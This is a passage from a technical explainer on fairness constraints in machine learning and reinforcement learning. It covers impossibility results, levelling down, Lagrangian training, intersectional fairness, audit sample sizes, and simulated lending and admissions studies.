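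The result settled part of a dispute about COMPAS, a score that American courts use to judge whether a defendant will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to get a high-risk label. The company behind the score replied that its precision was equal across the two groups. Both claims were correct. Among the 6,150 defendants in the data Chouldechova analysed, 51% of Black and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so a score with equal precision had to have unequal error rates.

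*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a similar result for scores that represent probabilities. The first condition is that the scores are calibrated in each group, so that 30% of the people who score 0.3 are in need. The second is that people in need have the same average score in both groups, and the third is that people not in need do too. All three conditions can hold only if the groups have equal rates of need or if prediction is perfect. They can hold approximately only if the data come close to one of these two exceptions.

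Yes-or-no offers allow a slightly wider exception. If the assistant makes offers only when need is certain, precision is 100% and the false positive rate is zero in both groups. It can then miss many people in need and still satisfy every condition, as long as it misses the same share of them in each group.

*The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) proves that no finite checklist of criteria can certify that a model is fair, and also recovers the result of Kleinberg and colleagues. The proof rules out exact fairness but not approximate fairness.

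### Which conflicts carry over to returns

The formula holds for any yes-or-no decision with a correct answer. It therefore applies at every step of a sequence, and a policy under stepwise equalised odds faces the same conflict with equal precision each time it acts. Returns also depend on what each decision is worth to the user. Suppose a needed offer brings a benefit b and an unneeded one a cost c. A group's average reward per user is then

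J = p · TPR · b − (1 − p) · FPR · c.

If both groups have the same error rates, subtracting one group's reward from the other's gives

J_A − J_B = (p_A − p_B) · (TPR · b + FPR · c).

With b = 1, c = 0.5, a true positive rate of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 0.2, the gap is 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27. Equalised odds conflicts with return parity whenever the groups differ in need, unless the assistant never offers help. The conflict remains even with perfect prediction, because the group with more need receives more help and so collects more reward.

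This conflict depends on how the designer defines the reward. If the reward is instead zero for a correct decision and −b for each missed need, a perfect assistant earns zero in both groups and satisfies both criteria. The gap of 0.3 disappears, even though the policy and the users are the same.

*No-Free-Fairness* (2026) proves impossibility results for criteria that compare average risk across groups, where risk can be measured by any loss that suits the application. The negative of a one-step return is one such loss. The paper studies decision rules learned from a fixed data distribution, so its results do not automatically cover a policy that changes its users' later needs.

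Equal action rates and equal returns also conflict when groups respond differently to the same action, as in the salt example. *Responsible Uplift Modeling* (Idan and Li, 2025) describes a similar hypothetical case in which Amazon sends Whole Foods coupons at equal rates to Black and other customers, but fewer Black customers respond because premium grocery shops are scarce in their neighbourhoods. In simulated hiring and fraud detection, *Fairness-Aware Reinforcement Learning (FAReL)* (2025) found that fairness between groups did not necessarily mean fairness between individuals, or vice versa.

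### A worked example with three policies

Whether a policy can equalise returns, and at what price, depends on which policies are available. Take a chatbot with two preference groups, where group A makes up 80% of users and group B 20%. The return is the share of requests that the chatbot answers to the user's satisfaction, and its operator has three policies to choose from:

| Policy | Group A | Group B | Gap | Average |
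|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, trained on everyone's pooled ratings | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.740 |
| Compromise, in a style that suits both groups fairly well | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.08 | 0.704 |
| Stock, with the same brief answers for everyone | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.500 |

The operator can also mix policies by drawing one at random for each conversation. Without a constraint, Standard has the highest average. If a limit on the gap rules out using Standard alone, the best choice is a mixture that just meets the limit. When a share w of conversations use Standard and the rest use Compromise, the gap is 0.30w + 0.08(1 − w), so a limit of 0.10 gives w = 1/11. For limits below 0.08, the operator has to mix Compromise with Stock.

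| Largest gap allowed | Best policy | Group A | Group B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | Standard | 0.800 | 0.500 | 0.740 |
| 0.10 | 9% Standard, 91% Compromise | 0.727 | 0.627 | 0.707 |
| 0.08 | Compromise | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.704 |
| 0.05 | 62.5% Compromise, 37.5% Stock | 0.638 | 0.588 | 0.628 |
| 0 | Stock | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

A limit of 0.10 has the intended effect. Compared with Standard, group B gains about 13 percentage points and group A loses about 7. Tightening the limit from 0.10 to 0.05 makes both groups worse off, group A by 9 points and group B by 4. At a limit of zero, group B is back at its Standard level, while group A is 30 points below its own. The gap between the groups narrows with each tighter limit, so an operator who saw only the gap would think each change was an improvement.

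The Lagrange multiplier at the optimum is the rate at which the average rises as the limit on the gap loosens. Between gaps of 0.08 and 0.30, the average rises by 0.036, so the multiplier is 0.036 / 0.22, or about 0.16. Below 0.08, it is 0.204 / 0.08, or 2.55. The multiplier rises sixteenfold when the limit tightens past 0.08, which is also where tightening stops helping group B, but the multiplier measures only the effect on the average.

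With a fixed penalty on the gap, the chosen policy changes abruptly as the penalty's weight increases. In the salt example, it switches from Standard to Compromise at a weight of 0.16, and from Compromise to Stock at 2.55. Too heavy a penalty can even widen the gap. Idan and Li point out that equalising outcomes requires accurate predictions of how people will respond, and a heavy penalty makes those predictions worse.

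### Levelling down

Levelling down means closing a gap by making the better-served group worse off without making the other group better off. Replacing Standard with Stock is a clear case, but replacing it with Compromise is not, because group A's loss makes group B's gain possible.

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, use cancer screening to show how closing a gap between groups can harm one without helping the other. Suppose a system misses more future cancers among Black patients than among white ones. Its designers can reclassify uncertain "low risk" Black patients as "high risk", which catches more cancers but also leads to more needless scans. If a gap remains when further reclassification would reduce accuracy too much, the only way to close it is to reclassify some white patients as low risk, which leaves more cancers undetected and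 helps no Black patient.

Parity requires two rates to be equal without specifying their level, so the level depends on the training objective. Changing the decisions where the model's predictions are least certain reduces accuracy least, and both groups have such cases. The algorithm therefore tends to raise one group's rate and lower the other's until they are equal. Mittelstadt and colleagues observed this with two widely used fairness toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360, but they concede that some of these drops may not be true levelling down, since they could be necessary for the other group's gain. They also cite a review of computer-vision systems in which most fairness methods narrowed the gap by lowering the average detection rate of every group.

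Fairness penalties can have a similar effect. A model is Pareto efficient if no group can do better without another doing worse. In the chatbot example, no policy that uses Stock is Pareto efficient. *Fairness-informed Pareto Optimization* (2026) found that, in three classification tasks, adding a fairness penalty moved models well away from the Pareto-efficient ones.

The problem is worse if the chatbot can tell which group a user belongs to. It could then give Standard to group A and Compromise to group B, for returns of 0.80 and 0.64. Each group would get the best service available to it, but the gap would be 0.16. To meet a limit of 0.10, the operator would have to reduce group A's return to 0.74, because nothing could raise group B's. If an assistant already personalises well, a limit on the gap may therefore only make service worse.

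### Three remedies

**A floor for each group.** The operator could require a return of at least 0.60 for every group. When all users share one policy, the best choice is 29% Standard and 71% Compromise, which gives returns of 0.743 for group A and 0.60 for group B. Group A's return falls only as far as is needed to bring group B's up to the floor. Stock is not used, because lowering group A's return does not help to meet a floor. With separate policies, the returns of 0.80 and 0.64 already meet the floor.

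Mittelstadt and colleagues tested floors on census data, in a task where an algorithm predicts who has a high income. Ordinary demographic parity raised women's rate of positive decisions and lowered men's. A floor raised women's rate to the men's level and left men's unchanged, but reduced accuracy more than ordinary parity did. A lower floor gave women the same rate as ordinary parity without lowering men's, and reduced accuracy less. Most of the comparisons use training data, and nothing limited the number of positive decisions. An assistant with a fixed number of human advisers could not always raise one group's rate without lowering another's.

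Someone has to choose the floor. In the shared-policy example, a floor of 0.50 changes nothing, and no policy can meet a floor of 0.65. The choice of what to measure also matters. Diana, Gill and colleagues (2020) note in *Minimax Group Fairness* that a model can reduce every group's false positive rate to zero by never giving a positive answer.

**A rule that no group may lose** relative to a baseline excludes levelling down by definition. But if the baseline is Standard and all users share one policy, group A must keep its 0.80, so the operator cannot change anything and group B stays at 0.50. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) suggests combining such a baseline with equal benefits for the groups. In the chatbot example, no policy satisfies both conditions, so the operator would have to abandon one.

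The rule is more useful when there are extra resources. *Fair Policy Learning under Bipartite Network Interference* (2026) compares ways of allocating an environmental intervention between areas with more and less poverty. The policy that minimised disparity gave the less poor areas a smaller benefit than the policy that maximised total welfare did. A budget of at least 30% was needed to guarantee the less poor areas the benefit they would have received under the welfare-maximising policy with a 20% budget. Adding this guarantee also left a larger disparity than minimising disparity without it.

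The max-min criterion, which maximises the return of the worst-served group, selects Compromise because no policy or mixture gives its worst-served group more than 0.64. Diana and colleagues prove that no group has a higher error rate under the max-min solution than under any solution that equalises error rates. The same reasoning applies to returns. If an equal-return policy gives every group 0.50, the highest achievable minimum is at least 0.50, so every group gets at least that much under the max-min policy. This guarantee applies only to comparisons with exactly equal outcomes. For example, the policy that meets a gap limit of 0.10 gives group A slightly more than Compromise does.

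Max-min has two weaknesses. First, it may not determine how well the better-served group does, as in the salt example. *Lexicographically Fair Learning* (2021) solves this by improving the second-worst group once the worst-off group has reached its best level, then the third-worst, and so on. Second, max-min allows any loss to the better-served group for the smallest gain to the worst-served. If a fourth shared policy gave both groups 0.65, max-min would select it over Compromise, although group A would lose seven points and group B would gain one. Diana and colleagues therefore let the designer allow a worst-group error slightly above the minimum, which can greatly reduce the overall error.

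### When strict equality may be worth its price

Philosophers' levelling-down objection to strict equality is that it benefits nobody in situations like the move to Stock. A standard example is a city that equalises access to public housing by abolishing public housing. Mittelstadt and colleagues add that withdrawing a benefit can insult the group that asked to share it. When a court ordered Jackson, Mississippi, to desegregate its swimming pools, the city closed them, and in 1971 the Supreme Court let the closure stand.

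Strict egalitarians argue that inequality is bad in itself, so a more equal situation is better in at least one respect even if nobody gains. Kuppler and co-authors, whom Mittelstadt and colleagues criticise, see no obvious reason why some people should deserve more prediction errors than others. That argument supports equal error rates when errors are unavoidable, but it does not justify adding errors on purpose.

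The case for equality is stronger when users compete. If the chatbot helps with job applications, better service for group A can mean fewer jobs for group B. Suppose each point of service to group A takes k points of benefit from group B. Group B's net benefit is then 0.64 − 0.72k under Compromise and 0.50 − 0.50k under Stock, so Stock is better for group B whenever k exceeds about 0.64. Stock would still look like levelling down, because both groups' measured returns are lower than under Compromise, but group B would be better off. This argument fails for help with cooking or a medical question, where k is close to zero because a good answer for one person takes nothing from anyone else.

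Levelling down can also be a temporary means of pressure. In Oregon, Benton County stopped issuing marriage licences to anyone until the courts decided whether same-sex couples could marry. A developer could similarly withhold good performance from a profitable majority until the product works for everyone. Mittelstadt and colleagues accept these justifications in principle but observe that machine-learning researchers rarely offer them.

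### What fairness costs while a policy is learning

Some constraints apply throughout learning, because a system can also harm people while it is being trained. Jabbari, Joseph and colleagues (2016) study a version of the merit-based condition mentioned earlier, under which an algorithm may favour one action over another only if the favoured action has a higher long-term reward. An optimal policy can always meet this condition, so the constraint only makes such a policy harder to find.

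"Fairness in Reinforcement Learning" (Jabbari et al., 2017) uses a chain of n states to prove how much its fairness rule can slow learning. In each state, one action moves a step forward and the other returns to the start. Every state gives a reward of 0.5 except the last, which gives either 0.5 or 1. Until the algorithm reaches the last state, it cannot know whether moving forward is better than going back, so the fairness rule forces it to choose between them at random. With 20 states it needs 19 forward moves in a row, which takes about a million steps on average. An unconstrained algorithm could get there in 19. In general, with k actions the number of steps grows as kⁿ.

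If the rule allows slightly unequal probabilities, learning time still grows exponentially with the number of states. Jabbari and colleagues give an algorithm for a looser rule, which forbids only favouring substantially worse actions. Its learning time is polynomial in the number of states but still grows exponentially with 1 / (1 − γ), where γ is the weight on future rewards. For two actions, the factor 2^(1/(1−γ)) is about 1,000 at γ = 0.9 and 10³⁰ at γ = 0.99. Jabbari and colleagues also prove that some exponential dependence on 1 / (1 − γ) is unavoidable.

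These are worst cases, and they do not apply to contextual bandits such as the salt app's, where no reward depends on completing a long sequence of actions. Like a minimum rate, the rule protects people only when each action selects a person or a group, as in hiring, so it would protect nobody in the salt app.

Requiring a contextual bandit to give similar users similar chances of each action permanently lowers its average reward, even if the designer knows everything. The bandit must change gradually from one action to the other, across a zone whose width is proportional to 1/L, where L is the largest rate of change allowed. Within that zone, the wrong action loses at most an amount of order 1/L. Xue and colleagues prove that the average loss is therefore of order 1/L² once L is large enough, so doubling L cuts it to about a quarter. In their test on census records, raising L from 0.25 to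 4 increased the accuracy of income predictions from 74.3% to 76.8%. On data about job seekers, accuracy rose from 54.0% to 57.5%.

The algorithm also loses reward while it learns. Xue and colleagues measure this loss as regret, the shortfall in total reward over T decisions compared with the best policy that obeys the same constraint. In their setting, regret grows as √T without the constraint. With the constraint and d context variables, it grows as T^((d−2)/(d−1)) when d is at least 4, and they prove that no algorithm can do better in the worst case, apart from logarithmic factors. For 10,000 decisions and five variables, √T is 100 and T^(3/4) is 1,000, ignoring constant factors.

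An unconstrained algorithm only has to find the boundary where the two actions are equally good, but a fair one also has to learn how many people lie on each side of it, at every point along it, to decide where the gradual change should fall. If the population is evenly spread, there is little extra to learn. In most of the simulations with four variables, regret grew at roughly the unconstrained rate of √T. It grew at about T^0.65, close to the predicted T^(2/3), only when Xue and colleagues built a population that varied along the boundary.

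## Training a policy under a constraint, and what is guaranteed

Several methods can train a policy to satisfy a fairness constraint, and their guarantees vary widely. The most common is the Lagrangian method, which turns the constraint into a penalty and adjusts the penalty's weight during training.

### The Lagrangian method, step by step

Suppose group A's return may exceed group B's by at most ε. The method trains the policy to maximise

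L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ · ( J_A(π) − J_B(π) − ε ),

where λ, the Lagrange multiplier, is zero or positive. Training starts with λ = 0 and repeats three steps:

1. Improve the policy so that L rises, keeping λ fixed.
2. Estimate the gap J_A − J_B under the new policy.
3. Add β · (gap − ε) to λ, where β is a small step size, and reset λ to zero if it has become negative.

The penalty's weight increases while the gap exceeds the limit and decreases while the gap is below it. If either group could end up better off than the other, a second multiplier penalises the opposite gap in the same way.

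In the chatbot example with 80% of users in group A, the Standard policy gave the two groups returns of 0.80 and 0.50, and Compromise gave them 0.72 and 0.64. Suppose the limit on the gap is 0.10, the step size is 0.1, and each round finds the best policy for the current λ. Standard is best while λ is below about 0.164, and Compromise is best just above that. For the first nine rounds the program uses Standard, whose gap is 0.20 over the limit, so λ rises by 0.02 a round from 0 to 0.18. The program then switches to Compromise, whose gap is 0.02 under the limit, and λ falls by 0.002 a round until Standard becomes best again. From then on, the program alternates between one round of Standard and ten rounds of Compromise.

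The average gap over a cycle is 0.10, but no single round has that gap. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) explain in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* that the usual guarantees for such methods apply to a mixture, which picks one of the policies from training at random. The mixture comes within a chosen error of the best return and breaks the constraint by no more than that error. The chatbot's operator would have to store every intermediate policy and pick one at random for each conversation to give users the promised average. But engineers normally keep only the last policy, whose gap would be 0.30 or 0.08, depending on when training stopped.

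The policy can violate the constraint during training, because λ rises only in response to violations. In the first nine rounds of the example, the gap is three times the limit. These violations harm nobody if the program trains on recorded data, but an assistant that learns from live users would use those policies to serve them.

Lu and colleagues get a guarantee for the last policy by changing the objective. They add a bonus for randomness, which makes the best policy change smoothly with λ instead of jumping, and they shrink λ slightly in every round. Given a good starting policy, the number of policy updates needed to reach an error e grows as 1/e^3.5, apart from logarithmic factors, so halving the error takes about 11 times as many updates. This bound does not cover the number of users needed. Unlike many earlier results of this kind, theirs does not require that an interaction can begin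 in any possible state. Their proof applies to problems with a finite number of states, and to policies built from a fixed set of features, but not to neural networks in general.

The multiplier can reveal levelling down. If α_A and α_B are the groups' shares of users, the objective can be rewritten as

L = (α_A − λ) · J_A + (α_B + λ) · J_B + λε.

Raising the multiplier λ shifts weight from the better-served group to the worse-served one. Once λ exceeds group A's share, α_A, group A's weight is negative, and the training objective improves when group A is worse off. This happens in the chatbot example when the limit falls below 0.08, because λ is then 2.55 and α_A is 0.80. *Group-Sensitive Offline Contextual Bandits* warns that a negative weight means explicitly harming one group to achieve fairness. An operator can prevent this by capping λ below α_A, but training may then end with the constraint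 still broken.

### Learning from records

*Group-Sensitive Offline Contextual Bandits* applies the Lagrangian method to messages reminding patients to collect a prescription. The policy chooses among 12 sending times, the reward is whether the patient collects the medicine, and the constraint limits the gap between women and men. The policy learns only from past records, which lack outcomes for the sending times the old system did not choose.

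To fill this gap, the program fits a model that predicts collections, then corrects its predictions with the recorded outcomes. The correction gives more weight to outcomes at sending times that the old system rarely chose and the new policy would often choose. The result is a doubly robust estimate, meaning that it tolerates errors in either the prediction model or the estimate of how the old system behaved. With more than two groups, each round adjusts only the pair with the largest gap between them. *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* trains reward models for chatbots with the same kind of Lagrangian, but uses the accuracy of predicted preferences in place of the return.

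The convergence theorem for the prescription method bounds the slope of the expected reward with respect to the policy's parameters. After T updates on n records, the squared slope is at most a term proportional to 1/T plus a term proportional to 1/n. The theorem assumes a smoothly changing policy and bounded multipliers. At zero slope, no small change improves the policy, but a very different policy might still be better.

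The theorem does not bound the gap between the groups. In one of the paper's tests, the final gap averaged 0.058, although the limit was 0.03. Also, n is the total number of records, but each group's return is estimated only from that group's records. More records from women would therefore reduce the total error bound without improving the estimate of the men's return.

### Small problems that a program can list in full

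If a problem has few enough states and actions, a program can count the outcomes of each action in each state and solve for the best policy directly. Deng and colleagues do this for the stepwise constraints described earlier. In each round, their algorithm estimates, separately for each group, how often each state and action led to each next state. It adds a bonus to the reward of rarely tried combinations so the next policy will try them. It then looks for the policy with the highest estimated return whose estimated gap between groups stays within a slack at every step.

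The slack allows for errors in the estimates. For demographic parity, each group contributes roughly

H · √( 2S · ln(…) / N ),

where H is the number of steps, S is the number of states and N is how often the algorithm has seen that group's rarest combination of state and action. The logarithm grows slowly with the size of the problem and the number of rounds. A small group therefore keeps the constraint loose for longer, and so does any group with one situation that seldom comes up.

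These allowances are very large. The paper's credit-score test has 10 states, 2 actions and 8 steps. In round 1,000, at 95% confidence, getting the allowance down to 0.05 would take more than 70 million observations of the rarest combination in each group. The allowance for equal opportunity is even larger, because the formula also divides by roughly the square of the smallest chance that a person is qualified. If that chance is 10%, the allowance is about 300 times as large.

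Deng and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the lost reward and the average gap both shrink in proportion to k^(−1/3) after enough rounds k, ignoring logarithmic factors. Halving the gap therefore takes about eight times as many rounds. The proof assumes that any state can follow any other with some minimum probability, that these probabilities never change, that the algorithm knows everyone's group, and that every round includes at least one member of each group.

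For equal opportunity, the proof also assumes that the training data record who was truly qualified. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) drops this assumption for decisions where outcomes are observed only for accepted people. Its algorithm predicts the missing outcomes and uses a confidence bound to account for prediction error. In three partly simulated environments, it performed close to an algorithm that had access to every outcome.

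### Avoiding violations while learning

Deng and colleagues' algorithm can break the constraint in early rounds. Song, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Group Fairness in Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, prevent this by applying the constraint to the largest gap in returns between groups that is consistent with the data. They extend the method of Satija and colleagues from one task to several, and limit the gap between every pair of groups on every task.

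For each group, the algorithm calculates an optimistic and a pessimistic estimate of a policy's return. It subtracts one group's pessimistic estimate from the other's optimistic estimate, and it may use the policy only if the result is at most ε in both directions. At first there is too little data for any policy to pass, so the algorithm uses a starting policy that the designers already know to be fair, with a gap ε₀ smaller than ε. If ε is 0.05 and ε₀ is 0.01, it keeps the starting policy until the highest plausible gap for that policy has fallen to 0.03.

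Song and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, no pair of groups exceeds the limit on any task in any episode. They also prove that the total loss of reward grows as √K over K episodes, so the average loss per episode shrinks towards zero. The main term of this loss is divided by ε − ε₀, the limit minus the starting gap. With a limit of 0.05, that term is four times as large for a starting gap of 0.04 as for one of 0.01.

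The theorem's assumption of a known starting policy is hard to meet. The salt app starts by sending reminders to each group at the same rate, but even that would not ensure that the groups' returns are close. The theorem also requires a limited number of states, dynamics that stay fixed within each group, and a separate policy for each group.

Every user gets the starting policy until learning can begin, and how long that takes depends on the smallest group. The uncertainty allowance for each state and action is proportional to 1/√N, where N is the number of observations from that group. The algorithm multiplies this allowance by the number of states and the number of steps, so 10 states and 8 steps give a factor of 80. Each episode in the theorem also includes a run with every group. If a group makes up 5% of users, a service has to wait for about 20 users on average to complete one episode.

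For problems too large to list, Song and colleagues use a neural policy and limit how far each update can move it. Their theorems do not cover this version. In tests on simulated robots, it narrowed the largest gap but did not close it.

### Many overlapping groups

A policy can satisfy constraints on sex and on age separately and still fail older women. With 10 yes-or-no attributes there are 1,024 combinations to protect, and with 20 there are more than a million, too many to give each its own multiplier. *Intersectional Fairness in Reinforcement Learning with Large State and Constraint Spaces* (Eaton, Hussing and colleagues, 2025) avoids listing the combinations by treating training as a game between a learner and a regulator.

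After the learner picks a policy, the regulator looks for the group with the lowest return so far and gives that group's reward extra weight. The learner then trains a new policy on the reweighted rewards. The regulator adds random noise to the running totals before choosing a group, so its choices don't swing too predictably. After many rounds, the average of the learner's policies comes close to the best policy that guarantees every group a minimum return.

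The theorem assumes that the learner can nearly solve an ordinary reinforcement learning problem in every round and that the regulator can find the worst-treated group without checking each one. For small problems, the required number of rounds is the larger of two quantities, one proportional to S⁶ and the other to ln(2G/δ), where S is the number of states and G is the number of groups. Going from 10 attributes to 20 multiplies G by about a thousand but raises the logarithm only from 10.6 to 17.6 when δ is 5%. The number of states matters far more, since S⁶ is a million with just 10 states. Eaton and colleagues also give a version for large problems and a simpler one for arbitrary groups. They use the simpler version in their experiments, but they know only that it converges eventually.

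Since the result is again a mixture, one policy in it may treat a group badly as long as others make up for it. Eaton and colleagues suggest counting only violations, so that a policy within the limit cannot offset one that breaks it. In the chatbot example with a limit of 0.10, this would rule out the mixture of Standard and Compromise and leave only Compromise.

Designers using this method need to account for group size when they set the floors, because Eaton and colleagues define a group's return as the total reward that goes to it, not the average per member. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, a group with 1% of the visits can collect at most 0.01 per visit, averaged over all visits, even if every member gets perfect service. No policy could then meet a common floor of 0.04, the figure in one of the paper's experiments. The method allows a different floor for each group, so the designer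 can scale the floors to the groups' sizes.

### A fixed penalty for neural policies

*Fairness Aware Reinforcement Learning via Proximal Policy Optimization* (La Malfa, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) takes a simpler approach. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is a widely used method for training neural policies that limits how much each update can change the probability of an action. The paper's variant, fair-PPO, adds a penalty for disparity to PPO's objective. The penalty combines the gap between groups in rewards already collected with the gap in future rewards, as predicted by a second network trained alongside the policy.

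The designer fixes the weights of both parts before training, and they do not change if the gap stays large. Training does not have to bring the gap within a set tolerance, and there is no theorem about the gap. La Malfa and colleagues tried weights from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25 and found no clear trend. For one criterion, the smallest disparity came from a weight of zero on past rewards and 0.25 on predicted ones, and heavier weights did not reliably reduce it further. An operator who uses fair-PPO has to find suitable weights by trial and error and then measure the gap separately.

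### How many users the smallest group needs

Whichever method produced the policy, someone has to check the gap, and this takes far less data than the theorems require. Suppose each user contributes one yes-or-no outcome, such as whether the chatbot solved their problem, and about half of the outcomes are successes. With n_A and n_B users in the two groups, the standard error of the measured gap is

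√( 0.25/n_A + 0.25/n_B ).

A common standard is to have an 80% chance of detecting a real gap while accepting a 5% chance of a false alarm. This requires the gap to be 2.8 standard errors wide. If group A is so large that its own error hardly matters, a gap of 0.05 needs

n_B = 2.8² × 0.25 / 0.05² = 784 users.

With group A's error included, the figures are as follows.

| Smaller group's share of users | Members needed | All users needed |
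|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1,568 | 3,136 |
| 10% | 871 | 8,711 |
| 5% | 825 | 16,505 |
| 1% | 792 | 79,192 |

Halving the gap to 0.025 quadruples every number. Repeated visits by one person provide less information than the same number of visits by different people, because one person's outcomes tend to be similar. If the correlation between two visits by the same person is 0.2, then 25 visits provide about as much information as 4.3 separate people, and no number of visits can provide more than 5 people would.

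Checking many groups at once needs a stricter standard, since some will look badly served by chance. With 1,024 groups and a simple correction for multiple tests, each group needs about 2,400 members to show a gap of 0.05 from the rest of the population, about three times as many as before. If the groups are equally common, the service needs nearly 2.5 million users. Eaton and colleagues' method makes it feasible to compute with so many groups, but a service with fewer users would still have too few people in some groups to detect a gap of that size.

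Old records give less information than a live test. If the old prescription system had used all 12 sending times equally often, only one record in 12 would show the outcome of the time a new policy prefers. The smaller group would then need roughly 12 times as many records as in a live test, unless the prediction model could make up for some of the shortfall.

### What no guarantee covers

All of these theorems take the reward as given. Blandin and Kash (2024), in *Group Fairness in Reinforcement Learning via Multi-Objective Rewards*, object to measuring fairness by the decision-maker's gain from each group when that gain is not aligned with the group's own, as with repeat loan applications. Deng and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that their method cannot protect people's well-being when the institution's reward differs from it. Suppose the reward captures 90% of the benefit to group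 A but only 60% of the benefit to group B. A policy that gives both groups a measured return of 0.45 satisfies return parity, but the true benefit is 0.50 for group A and 0.75 for group B.

Most of the methods also need group labels, which many services lack. If a service asks its users, the people who answer may differ from those who don't. It can infer membership instead, as Meta does with race in its advertising system, but errors in the labels usually hide part of the gap. For example, if a group makes up 10% of users and software labels 90% of the people in each group correctly, only half of those it assigns to the smaller group belong there, because it also mislabels 10% of the much larger group. If the true gap is 0.10, the measured gap is about 0.049, so the policy appears to meet a limit of 0.05.

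This calculation assumes that the assistant serves mislabelled people as well as it serves the rest of their true group. If the software infers group from dialect, it will miss members who write in standard English, and the assistant may serve them better than the members the software identifies. The measured gap could then be too large. To correct for such errors, an operator needs a sample of users whose true group is known.

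A constraint protects only the groups its designers listed. Suppose an assistant satisfies 70% of younger women and older men but 50% of older women and younger men. If the four groups are equally large, women, men, older users and younger users all average 60%, which hides the 20-point gap. Eaton and colleagues' regulator would find this gap because it can combine recorded attributes. It could not find a gap between people who like long replies and people who like short ones if nobody had recorded that preference.

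Finally, the theorems assume that each group's behaviour follows fixed probabilities. *Fairness under uncertainty in sequential decisions* (2026) observes that research on fair reinforcement learning has paid little attention to uncertainty, which unobserved processes and competing incentives increase in real social systems. If a group's behaviour changes, a gap can open even when the policy stays the same. Suppose an assistant handles 80% of simple requests well and 40% of complex ones. Two groups with an even mix of both will each see 60% success, but if complex requests rise to three quarters of one group's requests, its rate drops to 50%. The operator can keep measuring to detect such changes. However, if the group makes up 5% of users and supplies 100 new outcomes a month, detecting a gap of 5 percentage points takes about eight months, and by then the group's needs may have changed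 again.

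## Simulated users and small studies with people

Most tests of constrained policies use simulated people. Researchers write rules for how each person responds to an action, train a policy on those responses, and then measure how every group fares. Because they know the rules, they can check whether a method meets its constraint and how much doing so reduces reward. The results don't establish whether real people respond as the rules assume, or whether equalising the simulated quantity would benefit them.

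### How a one-step constraint can harm the group it protects

*Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018) gave an early warning about fairness constraints, using a model of lending. In the model, borrowers' credit scores rise if they repay and fall if they default. A loan can therefore leave a person worse off than a refusal would, and a constraint on current approvals doesn't account for this.

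In an invented example, repaying a loan raises a person's score by 50 points and defaulting lowers it by 100. The disadvantaged group has 100 applicants, of whom 40 have a 90% chance of repaying and 60 have a 40% chance. If the bank lends only to the first 40, their scores rise by 35 points on average, which raises the group's average by 14. But if the bank lends to 80% of the other group, demographic parity requires it to lend to 80% of the disadvantaged group too. It must then make 40 more loans in that group, each of which lowers the borrower's score by 40 points on average. The group's average score falls by 2 points instead of rising by 14.

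*FairSense* (2025), which analyses long-term fairness by simulation, cites a lending model in which a policy that satisfies equal opportunity in the short term can still produce unfairness in the long term.

### Lending and college admissions

In 2020, D'Amour and colleagues published a set of simulations for studying such delayed effects, and many later papers use them to test methods. Rezaei-Shoshtari and colleagues extended the lending simulation to compare one-step rules with policies trained over a sequence of 10,000 loan decisions. The simulation has two groups of applicants, one of which starts with lower credit scores.

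The table gives averages over ten training runs. The true positive rate is the share who get a loan among applicants who would repay it. The credit gap is, roughly, how far scores would have to move on average for the two groups' distributions to match.

| Lending policy | Bank's profit | True positive rate (advantaged, disadvantaged) | Final credit gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step, profit only | 3,671 | 92%, 32% | 3.08 |
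| One-step, equal opportunity | 3,794 | 83%, 73% | 2.71 |
| PPO, no constraint | 3,869 | 95%, 42% | 3.02 |
| PPO with a Lagrange multiplier | 3,440 | 94%, 72% | 2.52 |
| PPO with adjusted rewards and observations | 3,583 | 100%, 100% | 2.24 |

The one-step equal-opportunity rule did not widen the credit gap here. It ended with a smaller gap than the one-step profit-only rule, and the bank earned slightly more. Rezaei-Shoshtari and colleagues' method (last row) narrowed the gap further but cost the bank 7% of the profit it made under unconstrained PPO. Adjusting only the rewards worked about as well as adjusting the observations too.

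These measures leave some doubt about who benefited. A bank that approves everyone also has a true positive rate of 100%, even though some of those borrowers will default and lose credit score points. The credit gap can shrink because the disadvantaged group's scores rise or because the other group's scores fall. Both this method and the Lagrangian one aim at return parity, but the paper's three fairness measures for lending are credit scores, numbers of loans and true positive rates, which don't directly test whether either method achieved it.

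In a second version of the simulation, repayment also depends on a hidden trait, conscientiousness. The proposed method raised the disadvantaged group's true positive rate from 35% to 100%, and the bank earned 5% more than under plain PPO. An unconstrained bank can also choose the fair policy, so plain PPO had evidently missed a more profitable policy, and the 5% gain doesn't mean that fairness was free. With a different learning algorithm, the fair version earned 2% less than the plain one.

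The paper's other test simulates 1,000 college admission decisions. Applicants can pay to raise their test scores, but one group has less money to do so. Plain PPO admitted every applicant from the richer group who would have succeeded, but only 22% of such applicants from the poorer group. The proposed method raised the poorer group's rate to 100% and reduced the college's return by less than 1%.

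Lagrangian PPO did much worse on admissions, with a return 22% below plain PPO's. Within a run, its true positive rates for the two groups differed by an average of 34 percentage points. Averaged over runs, the rates were 85% and 79%, only 6 points apart, so some runs must have favoured one group and some the other. An operator normally deploys the policy from a single run, and its users could face a large disparity that the average over runs does not show.

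### Looking ahead when people respond

People may also change their behaviour in response to a policy. Yin and colleagues simulated two groups whose members can become qualified or unqualified. These changes follow a rule from evolutionary game theory, under which more advantageous behaviour becomes more common. At each step, the policy sets an acceptance threshold for each group. The reward is the share of the population that is both qualified and accepted.

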